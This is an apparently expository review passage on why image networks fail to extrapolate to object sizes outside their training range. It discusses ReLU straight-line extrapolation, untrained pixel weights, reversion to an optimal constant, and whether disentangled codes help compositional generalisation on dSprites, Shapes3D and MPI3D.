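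Other factors in MPI3D have too few values for a convincing test. The camera has three heights and the background three colours, so holding out one value leaves only two, and almost any rule can fit two points. A network trained on the top and centre cameras, labelled 0 and 1, can treat them as unrelated categories without increasing its training error. Its data don't indicate that the labels lie on a scale, or that the next value is the same distance away as the last.

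A more basic objection is that the object's colours have no apparent order. The *Dataset Card for MPI3D-real* codes them as white 0, green 1, red 2, blue 3, brown 4 and olive 5. In interpolation, green would be the missing value between white and red, although mixing white and red gives pink. In extrapolation, olive would be the next step after brown. The colour values in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* do not reveal an order either. On the colour wheel, the hues from green to olive are at 120, 0, 240, 30 and 60 degrees, and white has no hue. That paper also lists the colours in a different order.

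The background colour codes (purple is 0, sea green is 1, salmon is 2) are just as arbitrary. A person with perfect colour vision who had never seen the code table could not work out that olive is 5, so a network's failure to do so is not a failure to learn how colour works.

Shapes3D avoids arbitrary codes but has a milder version of the problem. Burgess and Kim space its ten hues evenly, so their order is meaningful. However, hue is a circle, so the last hues on the list are next to the first. If a network has learned the hues up to blue, a held-out magenta lies between blue, which has a high number, and red, which is numbered 0. A network that blended those two numbers would output a value in the middle of the scale, far from the correct one. Part of the drop from 100 to 62.8 on Shapes3D may come from such colours, and the average score does not separate their effect from that of size.

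These objections most weaken the claim that networks cannot fill gaps between familiar values. The claim fails on Shapes3D and mostly fails on dSprites once the symmetry is removed, so its remaining support comes mainly from MPI3D, which has arbitrary colour codes and three-value factors. The gain from pretraining on MPI3D is also hard to interpret, because the average doesn't show whether the network improved on joint angles, camera heights or colour numbers.

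The drop on new combinations of joint angles is the study's strongest evidence that an accurate network has not recovered the rule behind the images. Every colour, camera height and joint position occurs in training, so the choice of codes makes no difference. The joints have 40 ordered positions and move through half a turn, so their values don't wrap around. A network that had learned how each joint changes the picture would pass this test, but ResNet-50's score falls from 100 to 26.3. However, the test concerns the position of an arm rather than the size of an object.

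The single-factor tests on dSprites and Shapes3D are the best evidence about large objects. When size is the only factor out of range, neither the symmetry of the square nor the arbitrary colour codes can explain an error in size. These two problems don't affect the modularity finding either, since it depends on scores for familiar values. Built-in rotation, added coordinates, paired images and pretraining are very different methods, and none of them removed the problem with extrapolation. Small differences in rank between the methods mean little, because each supervised network was run with three seeds and the averages combine very different factors.

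### Later tests

*A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) still uses Schott and colleagues' composition splits for Shapes3D and MPI3D. Because the MPI3D split recombines only the two joints, a good score on it would not show that a method can handle new combinations of familiar colours and shapes.

Newer architectures have not changed the main result. In the benchmark by Camposampiero and colleagues, no network generalised properly to unseen values on any of the six datasets, not even those pretrained on ImageNet. However, the fixed lists of answers make this weak evidence about object size.

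*Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a different design. It took eight large pretrained vision models, including image generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and image encoders such as DINOv2 and CLIP, and froze them. It then fitted a linear readout to predict the direction from which a camera viewed a red and a blue sphere on a chequered floor. As the camera moved, the renderer adjusted its aim and zoom to keep the centres of both spheres at the same pixels. The readout therefore could not use the spheres' positions in the image and had to rely on perspective, shading and shadows.

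Ding fitted the readouts on 33 scenes with cameras on six circular paths and tested them on eight new scenes with cameras on four elliptical paths. Parts of the ellipses lay far from any training camera. A view counted as outside coverage if its distance to the nearest training camera was at least half the distance between the spheres.

For comparison, Ding trained a small network on measurements of the objects and their shadows, such as their areas and positions. On the familiar paths it was as accurate as the readouts from the pretrained models. Outside coverage, its average error rose to 63 degrees, compared with 90 for random guessing. Seven of the eight pretrained models stayed at 6 to 8 degrees, and the eighth, Stable Diffusion 3, reached 22. As with models A and B on dSprites, two systems with equally good ordinary scores behaved very differently outside the training region, but here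 one of them succeeded.

This is evidence that a readout can generalize beyond its own training data when it starts from good features, but it is weaker evidence about unseen factor values. Ding notes that the pretraining data may well have contained similar viewpoints, so the underlying model may already have been trained on views that were new to the readout. In the dSprites tests, by contrast, the networks without pretraining had no large objects in any of their training data.

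Predicting new camera positions also requires different outputs from predicting a new size. The training circles reached the far side of the spheres, but only at short range, so much of what changed outside their coverage was the combination of direction and distance. The readout predicts the cosine and sine of the angle, which always lie between −1 and 1, whereas the correct answer for a larger heart is a number above every training label.

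Results also varied with the objects. Extrapolation failed for some shapes whose appearance depends on the height of the camera. When scanned household objects replaced the spheres, the features still varied with viewing direction, but differently for each pair of objects, so these scenes did not share a simple encoding as the sphere scenes did.

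## Why does a good fit on smaller objects not carry over to larger ones?

Many different functions give the correct output for every training image, a situation called underdetermination. Models A and B were one example, since they differed only on the large dSprites objects. Training only lowers the error on the training images, and that error is the same for all of these functions. Likewise, training on discs with whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels does not determine the network's output for a radius of 30.

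More images from the same range may not help. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, put a limit on what such data can reveal. Suppose two rules differ by at most ε over the training range (as a root-mean-square average), and the labels contain random noise with standard deviation σ. Given n training examples, no method can guarantee a higher chance of picking the right rule than

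Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is a hundredth of σ, the limit is 52% with 100 examples and 69% with 10,000. If the rules agree exactly in the training range, ε is 0 and the limit is 50% for any number of examples.

Aguilar and colleagues also trained a network on sin x between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. Its average error was 0.3% in the training range and 155.9% beyond it. A ninth-degree polynomial can fail in the same way, staying within 0.01 of sin x in the training range but reaching about 796 at 3π, where sin x is 0. An otherwise identical network that received sin x and cos x as inputs, instead of x, had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. Its task was easy because one of its inputs was the correct answer, but the comparison shows that two networks can fit the training range equally well and differ greatly outside it because of the inputs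 chosen before training.

Sine and cosine repeat, so the new inputs looked like familiar ones. The same team's test on x² is a closer comparison because x², like size, doesn't repeat. The training inputs ranged from 1 to 2 and the test inputs from 2 to 10. The team took logarithms of the inputs and outputs, which turns x² into a straight line, and fitting a line then gave an error of 3.2%. TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data, had an error of 85.4% with the same logarithms, because its predictions stayed within the range of the training labels.

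A lower training error does not predict a lower error outside the training range. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks on a pattern of circular ripples, sin(x² + y²), and tested them further from the centre than the training data reached. Networks built from sine functions had a training error 6 to 116 times lower than an ordinary network's. At the new distances their errors were between 1.10 and 1.31, worse than always answering 0, and one of the versions that best fit the training data was among the worst. If training error doesn't determine which rule a network learns, other factors must, and Rocha and colleagues list the architecture, the optimiser, the scale of the random starting weights and when training stops.

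### Straight lines beyond the training range

The effect of the architecture and optimiser is known in some detail for ReLU networks, a common type whose units output max(0, w·x + b), where x is the input and w and b are learned. As the input x = tv moves away from zero in a fixed direction v, with t increasing, a first-layer unit outputs max(0, t(w·v) + b). This function has at most one kink, beyond which it either stays at zero or follows a straight line. In a network with one layer of such units, the output is a weighted sum of them, so it also follows a straight line once t has passed the last kink.

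This argument doesn't show how far away the last kink is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that for a two-layer ReLU network trained with squared error, the slope approaches a constant β_v that depends on the direction and the training data:

[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h → β_v as t → ∞, for any h > 0.

The remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof applies in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, an idealised setting in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns in infinitely small steps. In experiments, ordinary networks of various depths and widths behaved the same way. A straight line fitted to their predictions just outside the training range had an R² above 0.99.

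A network of this kind can therefore extrapolate correctly only if the target is nearly straight in each direction from zero. Xu and colleagues found that it failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots. It can also fail on a straight-line target, although their second theorem guarantees success there if there are enough training inputs and they cover every direction from zero. Errors were much larger when one input stayed constant throughout training or some inputs had only one sign. Images often don't cover every direction, because pixel brightness is never negative unless the engineer shifts it, and some pixels may never change.

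The shape of a network's extrapolation can depend on its activation function. Rocha and colleagues fitted networks to x² for x between −3 and 3. Beyond that range, their ReLU network roughly followed a straight line with the slope of the curve at the edge, which would give about 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. A network with sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU units, which are common in transformers, also gave straight lines, reaching about 1,100 at x = 200, where x² is 40,000.

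### A disc that outgrows its training pixels

Suppose that a network has worked out a disc's lit area, A, and has to convert it to a radius. The correct formula is r = √(A/π), a curve that flattens as the area grows. After training on radii from 5 to 20, a ReLU network could follow this curve closely up to 20 and then continue along its slope at that point, 1/(40π). For a disc of true radius r, its output would be

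20 + (πr² − 400π) / 40π = 10 + r²/40.

The network therefore predicts 25.6 for a radius of 25 and 32.5 for a radius of 30. It overshoots because a straight line rises faster than a flattening curve. Image models usually undershoot, as the ratios below 1 in the benchmark of Schott and colleagues showed.

The theorem doesn't predict an overshoot for a network that receives pixels, because enlarging a disc doesn't move its image along a line from zero. Moving along such a line multiplies every pixel by the same number, which makes the disc brighter but no larger. Enlarging the disc lights pixels that were black before. If each image is treated as a vector with one dimension per pixel, this changes the vector's direction, and the vectors for centred discs of radius 20 and 30 are 48 degrees apart.

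If every disc is in the centre of the image, the pixels more than 20 pixels from the centre have brightness 0 throughout training. In a fully connected first layer, each pixel has its own weight for each unit. Gradient descent changes that weight in proportion to the pixel's brightness, so it never trains the weights for these dark pixels. A disc of radius 30 lights about 1,570 of them.

Even a simple linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, has this problem. If its weights start at zero, gradient descent can fit all sixteen training radii exactly. The pixels within radius 5 together contribute 5, and each one-pixel-wide ring from there to radius 20 contributes 1. The pixels outside radius 20 keep a weight of 0, so although the model is linear in the pixels, it outputs 20 for every larger disc, including one of radius 30.

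A model that measured the length of the disc's outline could predict the radius correctly at every size. The outline is 2πr long, so the radius is proportional to it, and a straight line fitted to smaller discs stays correct for larger ones. A model can fit radii up to 20 accurately using area, outline length or individual pixels, but for a disc of radius 30 these lead to outputs of 32.5, 30 and 20 respectively.

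The centred-disc example leaves out several features of real experiments. In dSprites the objects appear in different positions, so most pixels are lit in some training images and the network learns their weights. A convolutional layer has no separate weights for the outer pixels. Real networks also start from random weights instead of zeros, so a large disc would shift the output by an arbitrary amount unless weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights during training, had removed the unused ones. Dark pixels can explain why a fully connected network's predictions stay near the edge of its training range when the discs are centred, but not why the convolutional networks tested by Schott and colleagues made similar errors on objects in varying positions.

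### What training examples can correct

Untrained weights can also occur deeper in a network. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) describe this more general problem with a formula that Domingos introduced in 2020. Each training step changes the weights to reduce the error on the training images, and this also changes the output for every other image that relies on the same weights. The size of the effect on image x from training image xₙ depends on the path kernel, which adds up the following similarity over the course of training:

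Kₜ(x, xₙ) = ∇fₜ(x) · ∇fₜ(xₙ).

The symbol ∇ stands for the list of slopes showing how the output would respond to a small change in each weight. With squared error, the output after training is

f_T(x) = f₀(x) − (2/N) Σₙ ∫ Kₜ(x, xₙ) [fₜ(xₙ) − yₙ] dt.

The network's output for a large disc is its output before training plus corrections that come from the errors on the N training discs. For every training disc, the output has a slope of zero with respect to the weights of the dark pixels, so these weights add nothing to Kₜ and training does not correct them.

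Guo and colleagues show the same effect without images. They trained a network of six ReLU units on the line y = 2x + 1, with inputs from 0 to 1.98. In one version, every unit was initialized to switch on at x = 1. In another, one unit was initialized to switch on only at x = 2, so it was inactive for all the training data and its threshold never changed. Test inputs above 2 activated this unit for the first time, and the test error was higher than in the first version. A ReLU network can represent this line exactly, so the target's shape does not explain the higher error.

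The original formula assumes infinitely small training steps. Guo and colleagues extended it to common optimisers, including Adam, for which it holds approximately and on average. Their proofs require a smooth network, but ReLU networks are only piecewise smooth. They also trained a network on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and found that the digits 5 to 9 did not form separate clusters in its gradients. This is evidence about new shapes, but they did not test new sizes.

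The formula allows an output to exceed the largest training label, because the corrections aren't weighted averages of the labels. This is true even though Guo and colleagues describe networks as interpolating between stored training examples. The straight-line theorem relies on a formula of the same kind, for the case in which Kₜ stays constant during training. The path kernel can identify the parts of a large image that training could not correct, but determining whether the predicted size will be too high or too low requires a calculation for the particular network.

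### Falling back on a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a pattern that looks like the opposite of straight-line growth. As images became less like the training data, the predictions for them became more alike and approached a constant. The constant was often close to the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that would minimise the training loss if the model could not see its input:

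f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ).

Here L is the loss and yᵢ are the training labels. With squared error, the optimal constant is the mean label, which is 12.5 for discs with radii from 5 to 20. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, it is each class's share of the training set. Kang and colleagues also used a Gaussian loss, where the network predicts a mean and a spread. The optimal constant for that loss is the mean and spread of the training labels.

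They tested the pattern on eight datasets:

| Dataset | Training data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | small photographs in ten classes | the same classes with noise, blur and other corruptions |
| ImageNet | photographs in 200 classes | sketches and artistic versions |
| OfficeHome | product pictures | other photographs, clip art and art |
| SkinLesionPixels | close-up images of skin | patients from other countries |
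| UTKFace | faces labelled with age | blurred faces |
| BREEDS living-17 | living things | other subclasses of the same classes |
| BREEDS non-living-26 | objects | other subclasses of the same classes |
| Amazon | product reviews | misclassified reviews by other users |

The unfamiliarity of a test set was measured by how easily a simple classifier could learn to distinguish it from the training set. The more unfamiliar the test set, the closer the models' predictions were to the optimal constant, the single output that minimizes average training loss. This held for all three types of loss and for both convolutional networks and a transformer, but the transformer was tested only on Amazon reviews, not on images.

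When Kang and colleagues rotated handwritten digits or added noise to photographs, the spread predicted by models trained with a Gaussian loss increased towards its optimal constant. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that unfamiliar inputs make every output smaller.

Kang and colleagues attribute this to the signal weakening as it passes through the network. Each layer multiplies its incoming features φ by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector that is the same for every image. For training images, most of φ lies along the few directions that W amplifies strongly. Less of it does for unfamiliar images, so Wφ is smaller. The loss of signal grows in later layers until the biases determine most of the output. Kang and colleagues measured this shrinkage in networks trained on digits, CIFAR10 and ImageNet. In the digit and CIFAR10 networks, they also calculated the output with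 the features in a late layer set to zero, and it closely matched the optimal constant.

The proof covers a much simpler case, deep ReLU networks without biases that are trained by infinitely small steps to sort inputs into two classes with an exponential loss. Training images produce large features in these networks, and if the network is sufficiently deep and wide, each layer has a single direction that features must follow for the final output to stay large. The measurements support the hypothesis that unfamiliar images miss this direction, but the theorem doesn't prove it. In a separate result for networks with one bias at the end, the bias depends on the labels of the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. This bias matches the optimal constant if those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole training set.

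Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. Digits altered to fool the network produced larger features than normal digits, and the predictions moved away from the constant. The same happened when they added impulse noise to the faces in UTKFace, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it treated uneven texture as wrinkles. Blurring the same faces did move the predictions towards the constant.

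Like impulse noise, a larger object may give the network more of whatever it uses to make its prediction, so the impulse noise result is a reason for caution about object size. None of the eight datasets tests size by itself. Kang and colleagues also assume that the labels are distributed similarly in training and testing, which is impossible when every test object is larger than every training object. Their results make it plausible that predictions for large objects return towards the mean, but don't establish it.

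If a network falls back on a constant, the choice of loss determines how harmful this is. Kang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR10 to predict rewards of +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for not answering. The optimal constant predictions are −3.5 for each of the ten classes and 0 for not answering, so the network declined to answer more often as the images became noisier. Size prediction with squared error has no option to decline, and the constant prediction of 12.5 looks like an ordinary radius. With the Gaussian loss, the network would also predict a standard deviation of 4.6, but a true radius of 30 would still be almost four standard deviations away.

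### Which account applies to a large object?

Rocha and colleagues try to reconcile the two patterns by suggesting that they occur in different networks. They expect predictions to grow without limit in networks with an unbounded output and no normalisation layers, which rescale the features inside a network. They expect predictions to return to a constant if the output is bounded, the network has normalisation layers, or the input has many dimensions, as an image does.

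The experiments by Kang and colleagues support only part of this division. Their networks for predicting rewards and ages had no limit on the output, but the predictions still approached a constant. They also trained otherwise identical networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or no normalisation, and features shrank similarly in all three. The effect therefore requires neither limited outputs nor normalisation.

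The number of input dimensions can't be the whole explanation either, since the straight-line theorem holds for any number of them. The networks in the proof by Kang and colleagues have no biases, so making an image ten times brighter makes the output ten times larger. The proof excludes this case by limiting the overall brightness of the input. The same network can follow a straight line as an image gets brighter and approach a constant as the image's content becomes unfamiliar, so the way the image changes matters at least as much as the type of network.

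*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) uses NTK theory to prove that infinitely wide networks with layer normalisation, trained until they converge, have bounded outputs at any distance from the training data. Layer normalisation rescales each image's features to a standard size, which largely cancels an increase in brightness. Batch normalisation, the type used in a standard ResNet, doesn't do this, because after training it rescales all images by the same fixed amounts. A network with bounded outputs also doesn't necessarily underestimate the size of large objects. If its output can never exceed 50, it could still output 32.5 for a disc of radius 30.

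None of these papers measured how predictions change as an object grows. A simple experiment would be to train a network on discs up to radius 20 and plot its output for radii from 21 to 30. The output would stay near 20 if the cause were missing pixel weights, but would fall towards 12.5 as the disc grew if the network were returning to the constant. The ratio r is below 1 in both cases, so the published ratios fit either explanation. Measuring the features in the later layers would show whether the signal had shrunk.

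### Does extrapolation require the exact rule?

Rocha and colleagues think both growth and the return to a constant have the same underlying cause. They argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes with a rule that has the same structure as the process that produced the data, so an accurate approximation isn't enough. They acknowledge that this is not a theorem, and it goes further than anything the other papers prove.

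The thesis sets two conditions for extrapolating correctly: the network must be able to represent the rule exactly, and the training data must be enough to identify it. A ReLU network can represent |x|, for example, and extrapolates it correctly when trained on both sides of its single corner. It can also represent a zigzag with fifty teeth, but it can't continue the zigzag correctly when trained on only three of them.

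One experiment tested networks with a built-in symmetry. The target, 1/r², depended only on the distance r from the centre. Networks designed to use only this distance had an error of 0.049 on familiar points and 0.046 at new angles. At new distances their error was 4.88, compared with 2.42 for ordinary networks. The symmetry helped only with changes in angle. Similarly, a network built to handle rotation has no rule for handling size. Architectures with scale built in try to supply that rule.

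Models that fail on large objects may still be able to represent the right rule. ResNet-50 scored 100 on the random split of Shapes3D, so it can represent all eight sizes very closely when it trains on them. The radius of a centred disc is an exact linear function of the pixels, with each ring adding 1. A linear model still fails on larger discs because the training discs don't determine the outer weights. The unused unit in the network trained on y = 2x + 1 is a similar case. In all of these cases, the training data don't identify the rule, which is underdetermination again. These failures give no particular support to the claim that neural networks fail because they can't represent the right rule.

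The thesis is also hard to test with partial successes. Rocha and colleagues would accept as a counterexample a network that matched a curved rule exactly on deliberately difficult new inputs and didn't get worse further from the training data. The readouts in Ding's camera experiment had errors of 6 to 8 degrees far from the training views, which is useful but not exact, so they don't count against the thesis. The thesis also doesn't predict how large such errors will be. The straight-line model of a disc's radius follows the wrong rule at every radius above 20, but its error stays below one pixel up to a radius of about 26.

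## Does giving each factor its own code in the representation help?

Giving each factor its own code makes a representation easier to interpret, but in most direct tests it has not enabled models to handle difficult new combinations of factor values. There is even less evidence that it helps with values outside the training range.

Giving each factor its own code is attractive because fewer rules would then fit the training data. If one coordinate of the representation holds size and another holds shape, a large heart has the same size code as a large square and the same shape code as a small heart. If the training images include large squares and small hearts, the rest of the model has already worked with both codes. For an object larger than any in training, the size code must also keep tracking size beyond the training range. Separating the factors in the training images does not ensure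 this. Schott and colleagues note that the mathematical guarantees behind some methods for separating factors hold only for the training distribution.

### How the methods separate factors

In a β-VAE, the decoder receives a random sample z from the spread of codes that the encoder produced. For each image x, training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − β · D_KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is high when the decoder reproduces the image well. The second measures how far the distribution of the code, q, is from a fixed reference, p, which is usually an independent standard bell curve for each coordinate. With β = 1 this is an ordinary VAE. A larger β pushes the coordinates more strongly towards independence, which makes the reconstructions worse.

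Independence alone does not determine what each coordinate holds. Suppose size and position are independent, each has a standard normal distribution, and each has its own coordinate. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates that each mix size and position but are still independent, and a decoder can undo the rotation. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that, without further assumptions, images alone cannot determine which coordinates separate the factors.

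Paired images supply some of the missing information. If two images differ only in size, both coordinates of the rotated code change, but only one coordinate of the separated code does. Ada-GVAE compares the codes of the two images and assumes that the coordinates that differ most belong to the factors that changed. It averages the other coordinates across the pair, which favours representations where a change in one factor affects few coordinates.

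Most of the studies below measure separation with the DCI disentanglement score, which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018. A simple model learns to predict the factors from the coordinates. If P_ij is the share of coordinate i's weight that goes to factor j, and there are J factors, the coordinate's score is

d_i = 1 + Σⱼ P_ij log_J P_ij.

A coordinate that serves only one factor scores 1. If it serves two out of five factors equally, it scores 1 − log₅ 2 = 0.57. The overall score averages the coordinates' scores, giving more weight to the more important coordinates.

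### Squares that never appeared on the right

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, trained auto-encoders to reproduce images from dSprites and Shapes3D. They graded their tests by how much they left out of training:

- **One combination missing.** They divided each dSprites factor into three ranges, which gives 3⁵ = 243 blocks, and removed one block. It contained ellipses in the bottom right corner within one range of angles and sizes.
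- **A range of combinations missing.** They removed all squares in the right half of the image. Squares still appeared on the left, and ellipses and hearts still appeared on the right.
- **Extrapolation.** They removed every image with an object beyond a certain horizontal position, such as the middle. In Shapes3D, they removed half of the floor colours.

The paper tested an ordinary VAE, β-VAEs with β set to 8 and 12, and three versions of FactorVAE, which penalises dependence between the coordinates more directly. Each model ran with three seeds, and the paper reports the runs with the highest disentanglement.

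All the models could reproduce the single missing block, but none succeeded on the other two tests. Removing large squares instead of squares on the right gave very similar results, so the failure extends to new pairings of size and shape. The models varied widely in how well they separated the factors, but this affected only the kind of mistake they made. Less disentangled models drew a blob in the right place, while more disentangled ones drew a familiar shape there, usually the one closest in pixels to the missing square.

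No model achieved perfect separation, so better separation might still have solved the problem. To check, Montero and colleagues removed the encoder and gave the decoder the true factor values. This decoder had a lower reconstruction error than the full models on the missing combinations, but its pictures still lacked the right shape.

They also tried a task that requires the model to recombine factors. Given two images and an instruction such as "shape", the model has to redraw the first image with the shape from the second. This produced high disentanglement without extra pressure from β. The errors below are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

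| Test | Disentanglement | Error in training | Error on missing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combination missing | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| Range of combinations missing | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| Extrapolation | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

The huge extrapolation error is weak evidence about object size, since neither extrapolation test removed a size from training. When no training object is in the right half, the pixels near the right edge are black in every training image, so the decoder learns to keep them black whatever code it receives. A larger object, however, would mostly light pixels that smaller objects had already lit in other positions. Montero and colleagues also point out that extrapolation isn't a matter of recombining familiar values, so separate codes may not be enough.

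### Encoder errors and decoder errors

When an auto-encoder produces the wrong picture, the error can come from its encoder or its decoder. For example, the encoder can give a square on the right the wrong code, or the decoder can draw the wrong picture from a correct code. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) examined the codes to distinguish these errors.

The experiments used the task with two images and an instruction, mostly with models that separated the factors almost perfectly in training. On dSprites, the codes of the training images formed a grid, with a row for each shape and a column for each position. Squares on the right were left out of training, so their codes should have filled the empty cells in the row for squares. Instead, their codes were shifted towards those of combinations seen in training, which is an encoder error.

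An encoder that learns together with a faulty decoder might pick up the decoder's faults. One experiment therefore used a frozen decoder from a model trained on all of dSprites. A new encoder was then trained with it on data that had no squares on the right side of the image. The decoder could draw these squares if it received the correct code, but the new encoder mostly failed to produce it. Networks trained to predict the true factor values, without a decoder, made similar errors.

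Together with the 2021 experiment, this shows that correcting only the encoder or only the decoder isn't enough, since the decoder failed even when it received perfect codes, and the encoder failed even when its decoder could use such codes.

The 2022 study also found that success depended on which factors the missing combinations involved. These results are for one design, a Wasserstein auto-encoder (WAE), which constrains its codes less tightly than a VAE does. All five models had disentanglement scores of about 0.95 or more. The errors are squared pixel errors, so they can be compared within a row but not between datasets.

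| Dataset | Missing combinations | Error in training | Error on missing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | squares on the right | 2.0 | 45.1 |
| Shapes3D | pill shapes in blue to purple colours | 7.5 | 224.2 |
| Shapes3D | certain floor colours with certain wall colours | 5.9 | 32.9 |
| MPI3D | cylinders with certain arm angles | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| MPI3D | cylinders and spheres on a salmon background | 1.7 | 2.5 |

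The researchers count the third and fifth rows as successes. The error in the third row still rose more than fivefold, but in a second version of the model it rose only from 5.1 to 6.4.

Montero and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the factors interact. Floor colour and wall colour affect different pixels, so a model can learn each separately and get every combination right. Shape and horizontal position jointly determine whether a pixel is black or white, so the model has to learn how they combine. On this account, object size is a difficult factor, because it determines the object's outline together with shape and position.

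Another possibility was that shape causes trouble because it has no order. CascadeVAE has separate discrete codes for categories such as shape, but it also replaced squares missing from the training images with other shapes. This is weak evidence, because CascadeVAE did not separate the factors well even on the training images. LieGroupVAE, which has a more flexible code for each factor, did separate them well. It succeeded on the floor and wall colours but failed on the pill shapes and the squares.

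The position of the gap in the training data matters too. On images of a single circle, a model trained without circles in the middle of the canvas could still draw them there, and its error rose only from 116 to 158. When the gap was in a corner, the error rose from 114 to 4,313. Every horizontal and vertical position occurred in training in both cases, but only the middle gap had training examples on all sides. Large hearts are at the end of the size range, so leaving them out of training creates a gap more like the one in the corner.

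### Why other studies found a benefit

Träuble and colleagues report a more encouraging result for new combinations that include size. They trained VAEs on versions of Shapes3D in which two factors were correlated. In one version, larger objects tended to come with larger viewing angles, according to

p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²),

where c₁ and c₂ are the two factors, α puts them on the same scale and σ sets how closely they go together. With the strongest correlation, large objects at small viewing angles had practically no chance of appearing in training. A model trained on these images could nevertheless reproduce such objects. The codes of its training images formed a slanted grid, with lines of equal size crossing lines of equal angle, and the codes of the new combinations continued the grid where those lines would have met.

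The model succeeded even though it had mixed size and viewing angle. One coordinate followed their joint increase, and another followed deviations from it. Träuble and colleagues prove that some such mixing is necessary for the best possible fit to correlated data. If two independent coordinates held size and angle separately, the decoder would generate every combination, including those that never occur in training. A model can evidently continue a grid without having one coordinate per factor, but this result doesn't show that disentanglement is useless, because the same model had separated the other factors well.

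Three differences help explain why this test went better than the one with squares. First, size and viewing angle have an order, unlike shape, so a model can continue lines of codes in a consistent direction. Second, the viewing angle also changes how the walls and floor appear, so a model can estimate it without looking at the object, and the two factors interact less than shape and position do in dSprites. Third, the detailed analysis covers one model, chosen for its high disentanglement score, although the appendix shows similar patterns in others. Every size and every angle occurred somewhere in training, so the test covered new combinations of sizes and angles, not sizes beyond the training range.

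Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, tested representations on prediction rather than drawing. They trained 1,080 models on simulated images of a robot arm and a cube, with seven partly correlated factors. They then measured how well other models could make predictions from these representations when factor values were new or the images came from a real robot. Disentanglement was a good predictor of this out-of-distribution performance.

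This doesn't contradict the findings about squares, because Dittadi and colleagues compared models with one another, whereas Montero and colleagues asked whether any model got the missing images right. A disentangled model can make smaller errors than an entangled one and still be far from correct. Predicting a few numbers from a code also avoids decoder errors.

The benchmark with 17 learning methods gave a similar mixed result. Across the β-VAE and paired-image models, Schott and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.63 between the disentanglement score and test R², so a straight-line fit would account for about 40% of the variation in R². The correlation differed between datasets and splits, and for composition on Shapes3D it was not statistically significant. As a group, these models still scored lower out of distribution than the fully supervised networks.

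Schott and colleagues calculated the disentanglement score from the codes of both training and test images, which may have strengthened its correlation with R². If the size code is wrong for large objects, both the score and R² can fall, so the correlation may partly reflect a single failure. A score based only on training images would show whether good separation of the factors in those images predicts success on unseen factor values.

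### A readout that receives the true factors

In the benchmark, a wrong size prediction could come from the encoder or from the readout. Schott and colleagues tested the readout by training it on the true factor values instead of an encoder's output, so it only had to copy its input. R² was above 0.99 on every split, including extrapolation. In a second version, they reversed the sign of every input, because some methods can recover a factor only up to its sign, and the lowest R² was 0.996.

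This shows that a good enough code would have worked and that the main problem is in the encoder. It is consistent with the 2022 study by Montero and colleagues, in which the codes drifted. However, copying a number or reversing its sign is a linear rule, the easiest kind for a network to continue beyond its training range.

The check doesn't show what happens if the encoder recovers each factor only up to a nonlinear distortion. For example, a size coordinate might grow with an object's area instead of its width. The coordinate would still encode only size, but the readout would have to learn a curve and extend it to larger objects. Schott and colleagues say their experiment covers neither this case nor codes that are correct only up to a linear transformation, such as the 45-degree rotation above.

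A mild distortion would cause little error on dSprites, because the held-out sizes are close to the training sizes. Suppose the code is proportional to area, and the readout is accurate up to size 3 and then continues in a straight line with the same slope. It would predict 4.06 for size 4 and 5.25 for size 5, for an R² of 0.99 on large objects. A serious failure would require a much stronger distortion, such as a code that almost stopped growing beyond size 3. The encoder would then have lost most of the information about size, so calling the error a distortion would make little practical difference.

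### Networks that mix the factors again

In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) used a simple task to study why a decoder fails when it receives perfectly separated codes. A network receives a horizontal position x and a vertical position y through separate input units, and has to draw a blurred spot at that point. The training set contained every value of x and every value of y, but no spots in a square region in the middle of the image.

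The network failed in the missing region, typically by drawing several spots. Its picture for a new pair (x, y) was roughly the sum of two pictures, one drawn for x and an average of the training values of y, the other for y and an average of the training values of x. The network had memorised pictures and was adding them together. The same happened with rotated handwritten digits, both at angles between the training angles and at angles beyond them.

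To find out where the separation was lost, Liang and colleagues measured how each layer responded to small changes in x and y. Let J be the matrix of these responses and g = JᵀJ. Their factorisation score is

1 − |g_xy| / (|g_xx| + |g_yy|).

If changes in x and y move the layer's activity in perpendicular directions, g_xy is 0 and the score is 1. If they move it in the same direction by the same amount, the score is 0.5. The score was high at the input and fell gradually through the layers, so the network mixed factors that were separate in its input.

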